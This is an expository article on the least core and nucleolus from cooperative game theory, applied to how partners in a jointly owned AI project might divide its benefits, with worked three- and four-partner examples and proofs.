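# Least core and nucleolus as rules for dividing the benefits of a jointly controlled AI

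## A jointly controlled AI as a game between partners, and why the core can be empty

The least core and the nucleolus are rules for dividing a joint gain. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies parties who can make binding agreements with each other. The rules matter most when every possible division leaves some group of participants with less than it could get by leaving and working on its own. Both rules then make the largest such shortfall as small as possible, though they cannot eliminate it.

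An AI that several states, companies or other bodies control together may well be a case of this kind. Joint control can mean that the partners own a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), pool the computers on which it runs, or hold shares in the body that develops it. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, published a first result from a modest version of this on 1 September 2026. According to its *Frontier · Sovereign AI*, four sites in three countries trained shared models by exchanging only weights, while each site kept its own training data. The project's technical website, *Project Tapestry*, describes a later move to base models that the consortium itself would own. Partners keep control of their own data, models and deployment, as the AI Alliance stresses, so a group of them could leave and carry on with what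 it has.

The larger schemes are still only proposals. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized economies to pool computing power, researchers and data, because none can afford to stay at the frontier alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further, sketching a jointly owned project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and other founding members 15%. Countries that stop training their own frontier models would share 10%, and the rest would be for sale.

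### The terms

Let N denote the set of all partners, called the grand coalition. A coalition S is any group of partners, from a single partner up to all of N. The worth of a coalition, v(S), is what its members could obtain on their own if they left the joint project, and v(N) is what the project yields when every partner takes part. These values are hypothetical and hard to estimate. Using a single number for each coalition also means assuming that a breakaway group's earnings do not depend on what the other partners do after the split, which is a strong assumption for rival AI developers.

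An allocation x divides v(N) among the partners, and x(S) is the total that the members of S receive. Treating v(N) as a single sum to be divided assumes transferable utility, meaning that the partners can transfer benefits to one another one for one, like money. This is a fair approximation for revenue or for computing time that somebody would buy, but a poor one for military advantage or a say over what the model may do.

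A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose by merging, so that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. *Cooperative Games*, a university lecture (Strass, 2026), gives a counterexample in which two groups of programmers who strongly prefer different text editors may get less done as one team than as two. In a superadditive game, the grand coalition yields at least as much in total as any split of the partners into separate groups.

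The excess of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the amount by which its share falls short of its worth. A large positive excess is a large complaint. (Many authors subtract the other way round, so complaints are negative.) The core is the set of allocations under which no coalition has a positive excess, so no group can do better for itself by leaving.

With two partners, the core of a superadditive game is never empty. Each partner gets at least what it could make alone, and they can divide the surplus in any way. The core can be empty once there are three or more partners.

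### Three partners and 270 units of demands

Suppose that A, B and C run an AI that yields 120 units of benefit a year. Any two of them could leave and build a system that is nearly as good. A and B would make 100 a year, A and C 90, and B and C 80. A single partner could build nothing. An equal division of the 120 gives each partner 40.

| Coalition | Worth | Receives under 40/40/40 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
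| A and B | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A and C | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| B and C | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Any single partner | 0 | 40 | −40 |

A and B have good reason to object, but giving them more means giving C less, and then the pairs that include C fall short. Every division leaves at least one pair with less than it demands. The three pairs demand 100 + 90 + 80 = 270 in total. Each partner belongs to two pairs, so adding up what the pairs receive counts every share twice and gives 2 × 120 = 240, however the partners divide the 120. This is 30 less than the pairs demand, so the core is empty.

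If A and B must receive at least 100 together, C can receive at most 20, which is what C adds to the other two. By the same reasoning, B can receive at most 30 and A at most 40. These limits add up to 90, but the project yields 120. No partner can take any of the remaining 30 units without giving some pair a motive to leave.

Suppose the partners start negotiating from a split of 60 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. B and C get 60 between them but could make 80 on their own, so they leave, with B taking 50 and C taking 30. A now has nothing and offers C a partnership worth 90, in which A gets 50 and C gets 40. This leaves B with nothing, so B offers A 55 of the 100 that they can make together and keeps 45. C, now left with nothing, offers B 50 of the 80 that they can make and keeps 30, the same split as when they first left. Each move leaves both partners who make it better off, and nothing in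 the worths ends the cycle.

### The Bondareva–Shapley condition

The addition above is an instance of a general test, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found independently in the 1960s. Take a collection of coalitions and give each a positive weight λ(S), in such a way that for every partner the weights of the coalitions to which it belongs sum to 1. Such a collection is balanced. The three pairs form one, with a weight of ½ each, since every partner is in exactly two of them. The theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if

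Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced collection and its weights. In the example the left side is ½ × 270 = 135 and the right side is 120, so the condition fails.

For one half of the proof, suppose x is in the core, so that v(S) ≤ x(S) for every coalition S. Multiplying each inequality by its coalition's weight and adding them up shows that the weighted sum of coalition values is at most v(N), because each partner's share appears on the right with a total weight of 1. The other half uses the duality theorem of linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best value under linear constraints. By that theorem, the smallest total payment that would satisfy all coalitions at once equals the largest weighted sum that any balanced collection can reach. Here that total is 135, with payments of 55 to A, 45 to B and 35 to C, and the partners are 15 short of it. For three partners in a superadditive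 game, the pairs are the only collection that needs checking, so this core would be nonempty if the joint AI yielded at least 135.

The three partners still make the most by staying together, which yields 120. If A and B leave, the total falls to 100, because C makes nothing alone. The other two ways of splitting into a pair and a single partner yield 90 and 80, and three separate partners make nothing. Strass describes the same pattern in a case about three hospitals that need x-ray machines. A $5 million machine covers any two hospitals, and a $9 million machine covers all three. Sharing the large machine is cheapest for the city, but it saves the three hospitals only $6 million compared with buying separately, while any two of them can save $5 million by sharing a small machine. If two break away, the city's total bill rises to $10 million. The core can therefore be empty even when everyone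 agrees that staying together is best. In that case, the partners need a rule for dividing the proceeds other than "leave no group with a reason to go", and a way to make the result binding.

The best arrangement can still be fragile because superadditivity compares the whole project only with separate groups, while the Bondareva–Shapley condition also compares it with overlapping ones. The partners would earn 135 if all three pairs could operate at half scale, with each partner giving half its effort to each of its two pairs. If they could do that, and if half the effort brought half the yield, they would do it inside the joint project, and v(ABC) would already be at least 135. So an empty core always involves something that cannot be halved in this way.

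### Which AI projects have an empty core

The clearest example of an empty core involves a fixed prize that any large enough group can win. Suppose any two of three partners can capture a whole market worth 120. Each pair must then receive at least 120, so the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 360. But each partner belongs to two pairs, so those totals add up to only 240. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) gives the exact condition for all-or-nothing games of this kind. The core is non-empty exactly when some participant has a veto, meaning that no group can win without that participant. If the others can win without a given partner, they can claim the entire prize, so that partner must receive nothing. When nobody has a veto, this applies to every partner, so no division of the whole prize is in the core.

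A US veto did much to settle the bargaining over Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of 1964 on which Forethought models its AGI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, saw that their technology was not good enough, and decided to get the best deal they could from the United States. The worth of a European coalition was therefore close to zero. When no group can achieve anything without one particular partner, that partner has a veto, and giving it everything is in the core. The core therefore cannot be empty, though it may leave the other partners with little. AI could turn out differently. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that other democracies could make, and thinks they could build up their own capabilities with enough time.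 If several different groups could each do without any given partner, no partner has a veto, and the core is probably empty when the prize is large and indivisible.

High fixed costs, the usual argument for pooling, help keep the core non-empty. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, whereas the cost of running it does. Suppose three partners would each gain 50 from an AI that costs 90 to train. Together they would net 60, or 20 each. Two of them would net only 10 between them, and one alone would lose 40, so nobody would want to leave an equal split. When the partners are interchangeable, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller group has a higher worth per head than the whole. Sharing a training bill raises the worth per head with each new member, while sharing a fixed prize lowers it. Abecassis and colleagues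 also expect "winner-take-most markets" in frontier AI, so their partnership would have both features, and which of them dominates is an unsettled empirical question.

The core is also nonempty when the partners' inputs are strongly complementary. If one partner has the chips, another the researchers and a third the electricity, and the AI needs all three, then every smaller group is worth nothing and any division without negative shares is in the core. More generally, the core is never empty in a convex game, where a partner adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one contained in it. If the partners in such a game join one by one, in any order, and each receives the value it adds on joining, no coalition gets less than it could obtain on its own. The earlier three-partner example is far from convex, since C adds 90 to A alone but only 20 to A and B together.

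The opposite extreme is a game in which the partners' contributions overlap. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) studies teams of AI agents whose skills partly duplicate each other. It leaves open whether its game has a nonempty core, except when the skills do not overlap at all. If every partner adds strictly less to a larger group than to a smaller one, the partners' separate worths add up to more than v(N), so the core is empty, but there is also no case for a joint project.

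That leaves inputs which the partners can divide freely, such as computing time. Suppose each partner has its own uses for it, with diminishing returns, and a coalition pools its members' supply and spreads it over their uses. For any balanced collection of coalitions, the grand coalition can give each partner the weighted average of the computing time it would have had in its various coalitions. The total supply is exactly enough for this, and because returns diminish, the average amount yields at least the average benefit. The grand coalition therefore does at least as well as the weighted sum, and the Bondareva–Shapley condition holds. This result depends on the pooling, and diminishing returns in a single indivisible project would not guarantee it.

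A related result covers production in which output is proportional to inputs. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) applies it to operators who invest jointly in shared capacity. Resources add up across members, every coalition has the same technology, and the core is never empty. The proof also supplies an allocation, which prices each resource at what one more unit of it would add to the joint result and pays each partner for what it brought. No smaller coalition could earn more from its own resources than they are worth at these prices, so none can gain by leaving. Strass's lecture gives an example with 100 makers of left shoes and 101 makers of right shoes, where each pair is worth $10. The only allocation in the core gives the whole $10 to the maker of the left shoe. A non-empty core is therefore not always a good outcome, since a partner whose contribution is slightly too plentiful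 can end up with nothing.

### What the published proposals use

No published proposal for a jointly controlled AI appears to divide the benefits by the least core or the nucleolus. Research on federated learning, in which separate data holders train a common model, may contain something closer. The policy proposals mostly rely on shares. In Forethought's scheme, members invest and receive returns in proportion to their equity. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would encourage wide international shareholding in the companies that develop AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists sharing access and benefits among the drawbacks of including allies in a US-led project.

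Forethought defends the American majority by arguing that the most likely alternative to an international project is a project the United States dominates anyway. This is an informal argument from the United States' outside option, v(S) where S contains only the United States. Nobody seems to have made similar arguments for the other coalitions.

In the nearest published use, Harris and colleagues propose paying the creators whose articles, code or likenesses an AI system draws on when it answers a query or makes a video. The worth of a set of creators is the value the system would have produced from their material alone. Since the core of such a game is usually empty, they choose the least core, arguing that it puts the creators' incentives first. The least core often contains many allocations, and they take the most equal one, whereas the nucleolus would go on to reduce the remaining complaints.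 The creators supply material but do not control the system, so only the proposal's mathematics carries over to partners in a joint AI.

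## The least core: the smallest complaint that cannot be avoided

When the core is empty, the partners can relax its conditions by letting every coalition fall short of its worth by up to some amount ε. The ε-core is the set of allocations that divide exactly v(N) and satisfy v(S) − x(S) ≤ ε for every coalition S smaller than the grand coalition. At ε = 0, this is the core. As ε decreases, the set shrinks until no allocation remains. The least core is the ε-core at ε*, the smallest ε for which some allocation remains. No division of v(N) can bring the largest complaint below ε*.

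The ε-core goes back to *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (Shapley and Shubik, 1966), which studied traders whose preferences need not be convex. For example, a trader may value half of each of two goods less than the whole of either one. A jointly controlled AI that cannot run at half scale presents a similar difficulty. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* (Derks, Peters and Sudhölter, 2013) credits the least core to both Shapley and Shubik's paper and *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977), which appeared in a journal in 1979.

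### The linear program

Finding the least core means solving a linear program. The unknowns are the partners' shares and ε itself.

Minimise ε, subject to

x(N) = v(N)

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S except the empty one and N.

The first line minimizes ε, the upper limit on complaints. The second requires the partners to divide exactly the whole yield. The third applies the same limit to every coalition, so a shortfall of 10 counts equally whatever the coalition's size or wealth. The program allows ε to be zero or negative.

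The program always has a solution. Any division satisfies the conditions if ε is large enough. ε cannot fall without limit, because a coalition and the partners outside it divide a fixed total, so reducing one side's complaint increases the other's. Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025) point out in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* that the least core is therefore never empty, which is its main advantage over the core.

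The number of conditions grows quickly, from 6 for three partners to 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Maggiorano and colleagues note that finding even one allocation in the least core is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast in every case as partners are added. For a dozen states or companies, an ordinary computer can solve the program with its 4,094 conditions, but obtaining 4,094 credible worths would be much harder.

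For A, B and C, who divide 120, the conditions on the pairs are

x(A) + x(B) ≥ 100 − ε

x(A) + x(C) ≥ 90 − ε

x(B) + x(C) ≥ 80 − ε

and each single partner must get at least −ε. The pairs always receive 240 in total, so adding up their three conditions gives 240 ≥ 270 − 3ε, and ε must be at least 10. At exactly 10 there is no slack anywhere, and the pairs must receive exactly 90, 80 and 70. If A and B have 90 of the 120, C has 30. In the same way B has 40 and A has 50. Single partners, who could make nothing alone, have no complaint, so (50, 40, 30) satisfies every condition. The least core consists of this one allocation, and ε* = 10.

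### Why no other division does better

The table compares this result with an equal division and with an attempt to improve on it. Under the equal division, A and B are 20 short, so it seems natural to take 10 from C and give it to one of them.

| Pair | Complaint at 40/40/40 | Complaint at 40/50/30 | Complaint at 50/40/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
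| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If B gets the 10 units, the largest complaint is still 20, but it now belongs to the pair A and C. If A gets them, the largest complaint falls to 10. It cannot go lower, because the three complaints always add up to 30 and so cannot all be below 10.

The same reasoning works for any game, using the balanced collections of the Bondareva–Shapley condition. Take such a collection, leaving out the grand coalition, and add up its members' complaints with their weights λ(S). As in the proof of that condition, the weighted payments come to v(N). The weighted total of complaints is therefore Σ λ(S) v(S) − v(N), whatever the allocation. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the collection's average complaint, which no allocation can change, and the largest complaint is never smaller than an average. Every balanced collection thus sets a floor under ε. By the duality theorem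 of linear programming, the highest of these floors is one that some allocation actually reaches:

ε* = max [Σ λ(S) v(S) − v(N)] / Σ λ(S)

where the maximum runs over all balanced collections of coalitions smaller than N. In the example each pair has a weight of ½, so the formula gives (135 − 120) / 1.5 = 10. Only four other collections need checking. Splitting the partners into a pair and a single partner gives −10, −15 or −20, depending on the pair, and splitting them into three single partners gives −40. None of these comes near 10.

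*The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) gives a shortcut for collections formed by dividing the partners into separate blocks and taking, for each block, the coalition of everyone outside it. The three pairs are one such collection. With k blocks, the average complaint is the sum of the coalitions' worths minus (k − 1) times v(N), all divided by k. Here that is again (270 − 240) / 3 = 10.

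This makes a claim about ε* easy to audit. A partner who suspects that a better division exists can take the three pairs and their weights, compute one sum, and confirm that ε* can't be lower than 10, without searching through the alternatives. The partner can still dispute the worths used in the sum.

The formula also identifies coalitions that have the same complaint at every allocation in the least core. If the average complaint in a collection is ε* and no complaint exceeds ε*, every complaint in the collection must equal ε*. Maggiorano and colleagues call these coalitions essential. In the example, all three pairs are essential.

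When the least core spreads the shortfall in a superadditive game, it never gives a single partner less than that partner could make alone. Suppose partner i received less. Adding i to any group without it would then increase that group's complaint, so i would have to belong to every group with the largest complaint. But Yanovskaya recalls in *Consistent Subsolutions of the Least Core* that these groups always include a balanced collection, meaning groups that can be given positive weights so that, for each partner, the weights of the groups containing it add up to 1. If i belonged to every group in the collection, all the weights together would add up to 1, and any partner missing from one of the groups would have a total below 1, which contradicts balance.

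### How the ε-core shrinks

Each division of 120 among three partners, with no negative shares, can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each give everything to one partner. Each pair's condition limits the third partner's share to at most 40 + ε for A, 30 + ε for B and 20 + ε for C. Each limit is a straight line on the triangle, and as ε falls, the three lines move inwards at the same speed.

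At ε = 20 the ceilings are 60, 50 and 40. The allocations that respect them fill a smaller triangle with corners at (60, 50, 10), (60, 20, 40) and (30, 50, 40), and the equal division lies on its edge. At ε = 15 the sides of this triangle are half as long. At ε = 10 the ceilings add up to exactly 120 and the triangle shrinks to the point (50, 40, 30). Below ε = 10 they add up to less than 120, so the partners could not hand out the whole yield without exceeding a ceiling. With more partners the set of allocations has more dimensions, and the smallest nonempty ε-core may be a line segment or a flat region instead of a point.

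If the core is not empty, ε can usually fall below zero before no allocations remain. In the earlier example, three partners who share a training bill net 60 together, 10 as a pair and nothing alone. An equal split gives each partner 20 more than it could get alone, and each pair 30 more than it could get as a pair. Any other split gives some partner less than 20, so ε* = −20. A negative ε* is a safety margin. Here, a rival project would have to offer a group over 20 more than it could get on its own before the group gained by leaving. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) uses the least core in this way, to find the divisions that keep households furthest from wanting to leave a local energy-sharing scheme. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) states that, in general, the core is non-empty exactly when ε* is zero or less, and that when ε*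 is below zero, the least core lies in the core's interior.

Authors differ over whether to allow negative values of ε*. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) explains that ε* can be negative only if the program leaves out both the empty coalition and the grand coalition. Each always has a complaint of exactly zero, so including either would force ε to be at least zero. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) requires ε to be at least zero by definition. Its least core is therefore the whole core whenever the core is nonempty, and ε* no longer shows the safety margin. The two versions agree when the core is empty.

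### ε as a cost of leaving

Suppose any group that leaves the project loses 10 units. A and B would then make 90, A and C 80, and B and C 70, which is exactly what each pair receives at (50, 40, 30). No group gains by leaving. If the loss were 9, the pairs' earnings from leaving would add up to 243, more than the 240 they can receive by staying, and every division would give some pair a reason to leave. So ε* is the smallest uniform loss that can keep every group in the project, and the least core contains the divisions for which that loss is enough. An equal division would need a loss of 20. If the actual loss is higher than ε*, the partners have some freedom to divide the yield on other grounds without anyone leaving.

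In a joint AI project, the penalty for leaving could be lost access. A departing group might have to leave the model's weights behind and train a replacement, or lose its share of the pooled computers. Strass describes ε as a fine for leaving, but states may refuse to pay fines. Partners can enforce a loss of access without a court, provided that none of them holds a complete copy of the weights. They must also not count the loss twice. If A and B's worth of 100 already allows for the cost of retraining, that cost cannot also count as the 10 units that keep them in the project.

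How well a single allowance fits every group depends on what the group loses. Retraining costs much the same whoever does it, so a flat allowance per group is a reasonable approximation. Lost computing time probably grows with the size of the group, so the weak ε-core, which multiplies the allowance by the number of members, is a closer fit.

Unequal exit costs also change the shares. Suppose B and C have kept their own copy of the weights and can leave together at no cost. The three pairs' shortfalls must still total 30, so the other two pairs would need an exit cost of 15 each for any division to be stable. The only stable division is then 40 for A, 45 for B and 35 for C. A gets 10 less than in the least core because B and C can leave for nothing. The shares therefore depend heavily on who holds copies of what before the partners agree.

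Openly available resources also reduce what a group loses by leaving. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, study networks in which some links belong to players and anyone may use the rest. If the players own every link, the core is never empty, but public links can empty it. For example, two cables with different owners might feed into one public cable that can carry no more than either supplies. Each owner can fill the public cable alone, so each can claim the whole value. Openly published model weights could have the same effect in a joint AI project, since a group that leaves would still have them.

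With no exit cost, an outside body would have to add 15 to the 120 to keep the three partners together. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) call this subsidy the cost of stability in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*. *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation* (2018) proposes combining an exit cost with a subsidy and calculating how much of one can replace a given amount of the other. In the example, each unit of exit cost reduces the subsidy needed by 1.5 units, so an exit cost of 4 and a subsidy of 9 would be enough.

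An exit cost stops the pairs from acting on their complaints but does not remove them. A and B together still receive 10 less than they could make if leaving were free.

### What the least core leaves undecided

In the three-partner example, the least core is a single allocation. This happens whenever a superadditive game with three partners has an empty core, because all three pairs are essential and their equal complaints determine all three shares. With more partners, the least core can contain many allocations, some very different from each other.

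Suppose C is two companies, one with researchers and the other with chips, and neither adds anything to a coalition without the other. The largest complaint is still at least 10, and the least core still gives A 50 and B 40. It gives the two companies 30 between them but does not determine how they split it. They could take 15 each, or one could take all 30. If one takes all 30, the other can form a group with A and B that is worth 100 and receives 90. That group's complaint is also 10, so this split is still in the least core.

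A minor participant can even determine ε* while the share of an essential one remains largely undetermined. In one of Bigi and colleagues' examples, three producers can supply 1, 2 and 3 units of energy to a consumer who can take 5.5, through a manager without whom no exchange is possible. If joining is free, the scheme gains 5.5 in total. The smallest producer adds only 0.5 to this, and the rule does best by splitting that amount equally, so that the producer gets 0.25 and the others together get 0.25 more than they could make without it. This sets ε* at −0.25, and the least core then allows the manager any share from 0.25 to 4.5.

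Choosing among these allocations requires another criterion. Bigi and colleagues see this as an advantage because the partners may want a division with merits beyond stability. They also think the manager's share in particular needs separate consideration. Harris and colleagues use equality as the criterion, while the nucleolus is based on the complaints that remain.

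## The nucleolus: lowering the largest complaint, then the next

The least core can leave many divisions open because it minimizes only the largest complaint. Schmeidler (1969), in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, introduced a rule that narrows them further. From the divisions that minimize the largest complaint, it selects those that minimize the second-largest, then the third-largest, and so on through all the coalitions. An arbitrator who always deals with the most aggrieved group first would proceed in the same way. The division that remains is the nucleolus.

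### Comparing two lists of complaints

Under an allocation x, each coalition S has an excess of v(S) − x(S). To compare two allocations, we list the excesses under each from largest to smallest, leaving out the empty coalition and the grand coalition. With n partners, each list has 2^n − 2 entries, so four partners produce 14. The better allocation is the one with the smaller number at the first position where the lists differ, whatever comes later. This is called lexicographic comparison, because dictionaries order words the same way. For example, a list that begins 10, 10, −1 is better than one that begins 10, 10, 3, even if all its later entries are larger. The nucleolus is the allocation that ranks best under this comparison.

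Schmeidler's rule is restricted to allocations that give each partner at least what it could make alone. Applying the same rule to all divisions of v(N) gives the prenucleolus. The two can differ when adding a partner reduces what a group can make. Suppose A and B could make 130 as a pair, but the project yields only 100 once C joins, perhaps because C insists on costly restrictions, and all other groups are worth nothing. The complaint of A and B is then 30 plus whatever C receives, and C's own complaint is minus whatever it receives. These are equal when C receives −15, so the prenucleolus makes C pay 15 and gives A and B 57.5 each. The nucleolus cannot give C less than zero, so it gives C nothing and A and B 50 each.

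Sometimes the prenucleolus exists but the nucleolus does not. If two partners could each make 60 alone but only 100 together, no division gives both 60, so there is no nucleolus. The prenucleolus gives each partner 50.

In a superadditive game the nucleolus and prenucleolus agree, because every allocation in the least core gives each partner at least its stand-alone worth. They also agree whenever the core is non-empty, as Maggiorano and colleagues note. Some authors, including Iñarra and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, call the prenucleolus the "nucleolus". The two coincide in all the worked examples below, so one name is enough there.

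### A project with four partners

When C consisted of two companies, one with researchers and one with chips, the least core did not settle how they would split C's share. Now let the researchers be partner C and the chip company partner D, and suppose the researchers are of some use to A and B even without the chips. The four partners together can make 120. A and B could make 100 as a pair, 108 if they took C along, and 100 if they took D instead. A with both companies could make 90, and B with both could make 80. All other groups are worth nothing.

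The groups AB, ACD and BCD have the same worths as the three pairs in the three-partner example, with C and D together replacing the old C. Adding up their conditions again gives ε* = 10, so in the least core A must receive 50, B 40, and C and D 30 between them. ABC must receive at least 108 − 10 = 98, and A and B already have 90, so C must receive at least 8. ABD must receive at least 90, which A and B already have, so D may receive nothing. C's share can therefore be anything from 8 to 30, and D receives the rest of the 30.

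At every one of these allocations, AB, ACD and BCD have an excess of 10. Since these excesses are fixed, the next step is to minimize the largest excess among the other coalitions. The excess of ABC is 108 − 90 − C, or 18 − C. The excess of ABD is 100 − 90 − D, which equals C − 20 because D gets 30 − C. A larger share for C lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens at C = 19 and D = 11, where both are −1. All other coalitions have lower excesses, so the nucleolus is (50, 40, 19, 11).

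| Coalition | Worth | Excess at (50, 40, 15, 15) | Excess at (50, 40, 19, 11) | Excess at (50, 40, 23, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ACD | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BCD | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ABC | 108 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| ABD | 100 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | −15 | −11 | −7 |
| C | 0 | −15 | −19 | −23 |

The seven coalitions not in the table have excesses of −30 or lower in all three columns. C gets 8 more than D, which is the extra value that C brings to A and B but D does not. Choosing the most equal allocation in the least core, as Harris and colleagues do for creators, would give C and D 15 each and leave the group ABC with a complaint of 3.

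D might still object to giving up the last unit. Neither ABC nor ABD receives less than it could make outside if C's share is anywhere from 18 to 20. A split of 18 for C and 12 for D would therefore satisfy both groups, and the nucleolus moves one unit from D to C only to give ABC the same margin as ABD. After making the real shortfalls as small as possible, the rule then equalises safety margins in the same way, though the partners may care much less about those.

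### Why there is exactly one nucleolus

Suppose two different allocations, x and y, both have the best possible list. Their lists must then be identical. Let z give each partner the average of its shares under x and y. Since z divides the same total, it is also an allocation, and each coalition's excess at z is the average of its excesses at x and y.

Let t be the largest complaint, which is the same under x and y. A coalition has a complaint of t under z only if it has a complaint of t under both x and y. The lists for x and y are identical, so the same number of coalitions have a complaint of t under each. If these were not the same coalitions, fewer would have a complaint of t under z, and z would have a better list than x or y, which contradicts the assumption. So the same coalitions have the largest complaint under x and y. The same argument applies to each later value on the list, so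 every coalition has the same complaint under x and y. This includes each single partner, so x and y give every partner the same share and are the same allocation.

In the table, the five largest complaints have the same values at (50, 40, 15, 15) and (50, 40, 23, 7), but those of ABC and ABD are swapped. Averaging the two allocations gives ABC and ABD complaints of −1 each, instead of 3 and −5, so the average is better than either allocation.

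Uniqueness also means that interchangeable partners always receive equal shares. If they did not, swapping their shares would produce a second nucleolus.

A nucleolus exists whenever some allocation gives each partner at least its stand-alone worth. The allocations that do this form a closed and bounded set. The largest complaint is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it is continuous and has a minimum on this set. The allocations that reach this minimum also form a closed and bounded set, on which the second-largest complaint has a minimum. The process ends after finitely many rounds with at least one allocation left.

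Iñarra and colleagues, who give this argument, add that without the stand-alone condition one must first show that the solution lies in a bounded region. It does, because any allocation outside a large enough region would give some partner a share far below zero, and that partner's complaint alone would be large enough to rule the allocation out.

### The nucleolus lies in the core whenever there is one

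If the core is non-empty, some allocation gives every coalition at least its worth, so the largest excess at that allocation is zero or less. The nucleolus minimizes the largest excess, so no coalition has a positive excess there either, and the nucleolus is in the core.

*Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (Nguyen, 2016) gives a small example with three partners. Each could make 1 alone, A and B could make 7 together, A and C 4, and B and C 5. The whole project yields 12. The core contains many allocations. In the least core, C must receive 3, which leaves both C and the pair AB with 2 more than they could make outside, but A can receive anything from 3 to 5. The nucleolus gives A 4, B 5 and C 3. It is the only division in the least core that gives every other partner or pair at least 3 more than they could make outside.

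Partners who adopt the nucleolus therefore get a stable division whenever one exists. But if every stable division is harsh, theirs will be too. In Strass's shoe market, for example, the nucleolus must give everything to the makers of left shoes.

### Kohlberg's test

A partner can check a proposed division without repeating the whole calculation by using a test Elon Kohlberg published in 1971. The test starts with the coalitions that have the largest excess at the proposed allocation, then adds those with the second-largest, then those with the third-largest, and so on. The allocation is the prenucleolus exactly when each collection formed this way is balanced, in the sense used in the Bondareva–Shapley condition.

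Balancedness rules out improvements because the weighted total of a balanced collection's complaints is the same at every allocation, so a transfer that lowers one complaint must raise another in the collection. If a collection is not balanced, some transfer between partners lowers at least one of its complaints and raises none, and a small enough transfer of this kind produces a better list.

At (50, 40, 19, 11), the coalitions with the largest excess are AB, ACD and BCD. They are balanced because every partner belongs to exactly two of them, so weights of ½ each sum to 1 for every partner. The coalitions with the next-largest excess are ABC and ABD. The collection remains balanced when they are added, with weights of 0.4 each for ACD and BCD, and 0.2 each for AB, ABC and ABD.

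Nguyen shows that the test can stop here, without continuing through the lower levels. The amounts these five coalitions receive already determine every partner's share. For example, C's share is the difference between what ABC and AB receive. Any further coalition can join the collection with a very small weight, and slight changes to the other weights restore the balance. With n partners, this shortcut checks at most n − 1 collections, while the original test may have to check exponentially many.

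The equal split between C and D fails the test at the second level. At (50, 40, 15, 15), the second-largest excess belongs to ABC alone, so the collection is AB, ACD, BCD and ABC. C and D both belong to ACD and BCD, but C also belongs to ABC. Because the test requires positive weights, if the weights sum to 1 for D, they sum to more than 1 for C. Moving money from D to C improves the division because it lowers the complaint of ABC and leaves the other three unchanged.

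The test for the nucleolus is slightly looser when the nucleolus differs from the prenucleolus. If a partner receives exactly its stand-alone worth, the test may also assign weight to that partner as a coalition of one, because the rules do not allow its share to fall any further.

### Finding the nucleolus with linear programs

The usual method, known as Maschler's scheme, solves a sequence of linear programs. It starts with the program for the least core. It then looks for every coalition that receives the same total at all the allocations in the least core. Those totals are now settled, and the next program leaves the corresponding conditions out:

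Minimise ε, subject to

x is one of the allocations left by the previous program

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S whose total is not yet settled.

The procedure repeats this until only one allocation is left. In the four-partner example, the first program gives ε = 10 and fixes the total of every coalition that contains both C and D or neither. The second gives ε = −1 and fixes the rest. Allocations of 120 among four partners have three degrees of freedom, the least core has one, and the nucleolus has none. Since each program removes at least one degree of freedom, the procedure takes at most n − 1 programs for n partners.

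A coalition may drop out only if its total is the same at every allocation in the least core. It is easy to misjudge this from the single allocation a solver returns. Suppose the solver returns (50, 40, 8, 22). ABC has a complaint of 10 there, as do AB, ACD and BCD, but ABC can receive more at other allocations in the least core. Fixing its total along with the other three would leave C with 8 permanently.

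Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen (2020), in *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games*, base a different method on Kohlberg's test. It starts from any allocation that gives each partner its stand-alone worth and applies the test. If the test fails, the method finds a transfer that lowers the complaints responsible and continues it until another coalition's complaint is as large. Starting from (50, 40, 15, 15), it moves money from D to C. The complaint of ABC falls from 3 while that of ABD rises from −5, and both reach −1 after four units. The resulting allocation, (50, 40, 19, 11), passes the test.

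The nucleolus also has a consistency property that can shorten the calculation. Once A and B have their 50 and 40, we can treat C and D as partners in a smaller game over the remaining 30. C could join A and B, pay them their 90, and keep 18 of the 108. D could do the same and keep 10 of the 100. These claims add up to 28, and splitting the remaining 2 equally gives C 19 and D 11, as before. In 1975 Sobolev showed that the prenucleolus is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms including this kind of consistency.

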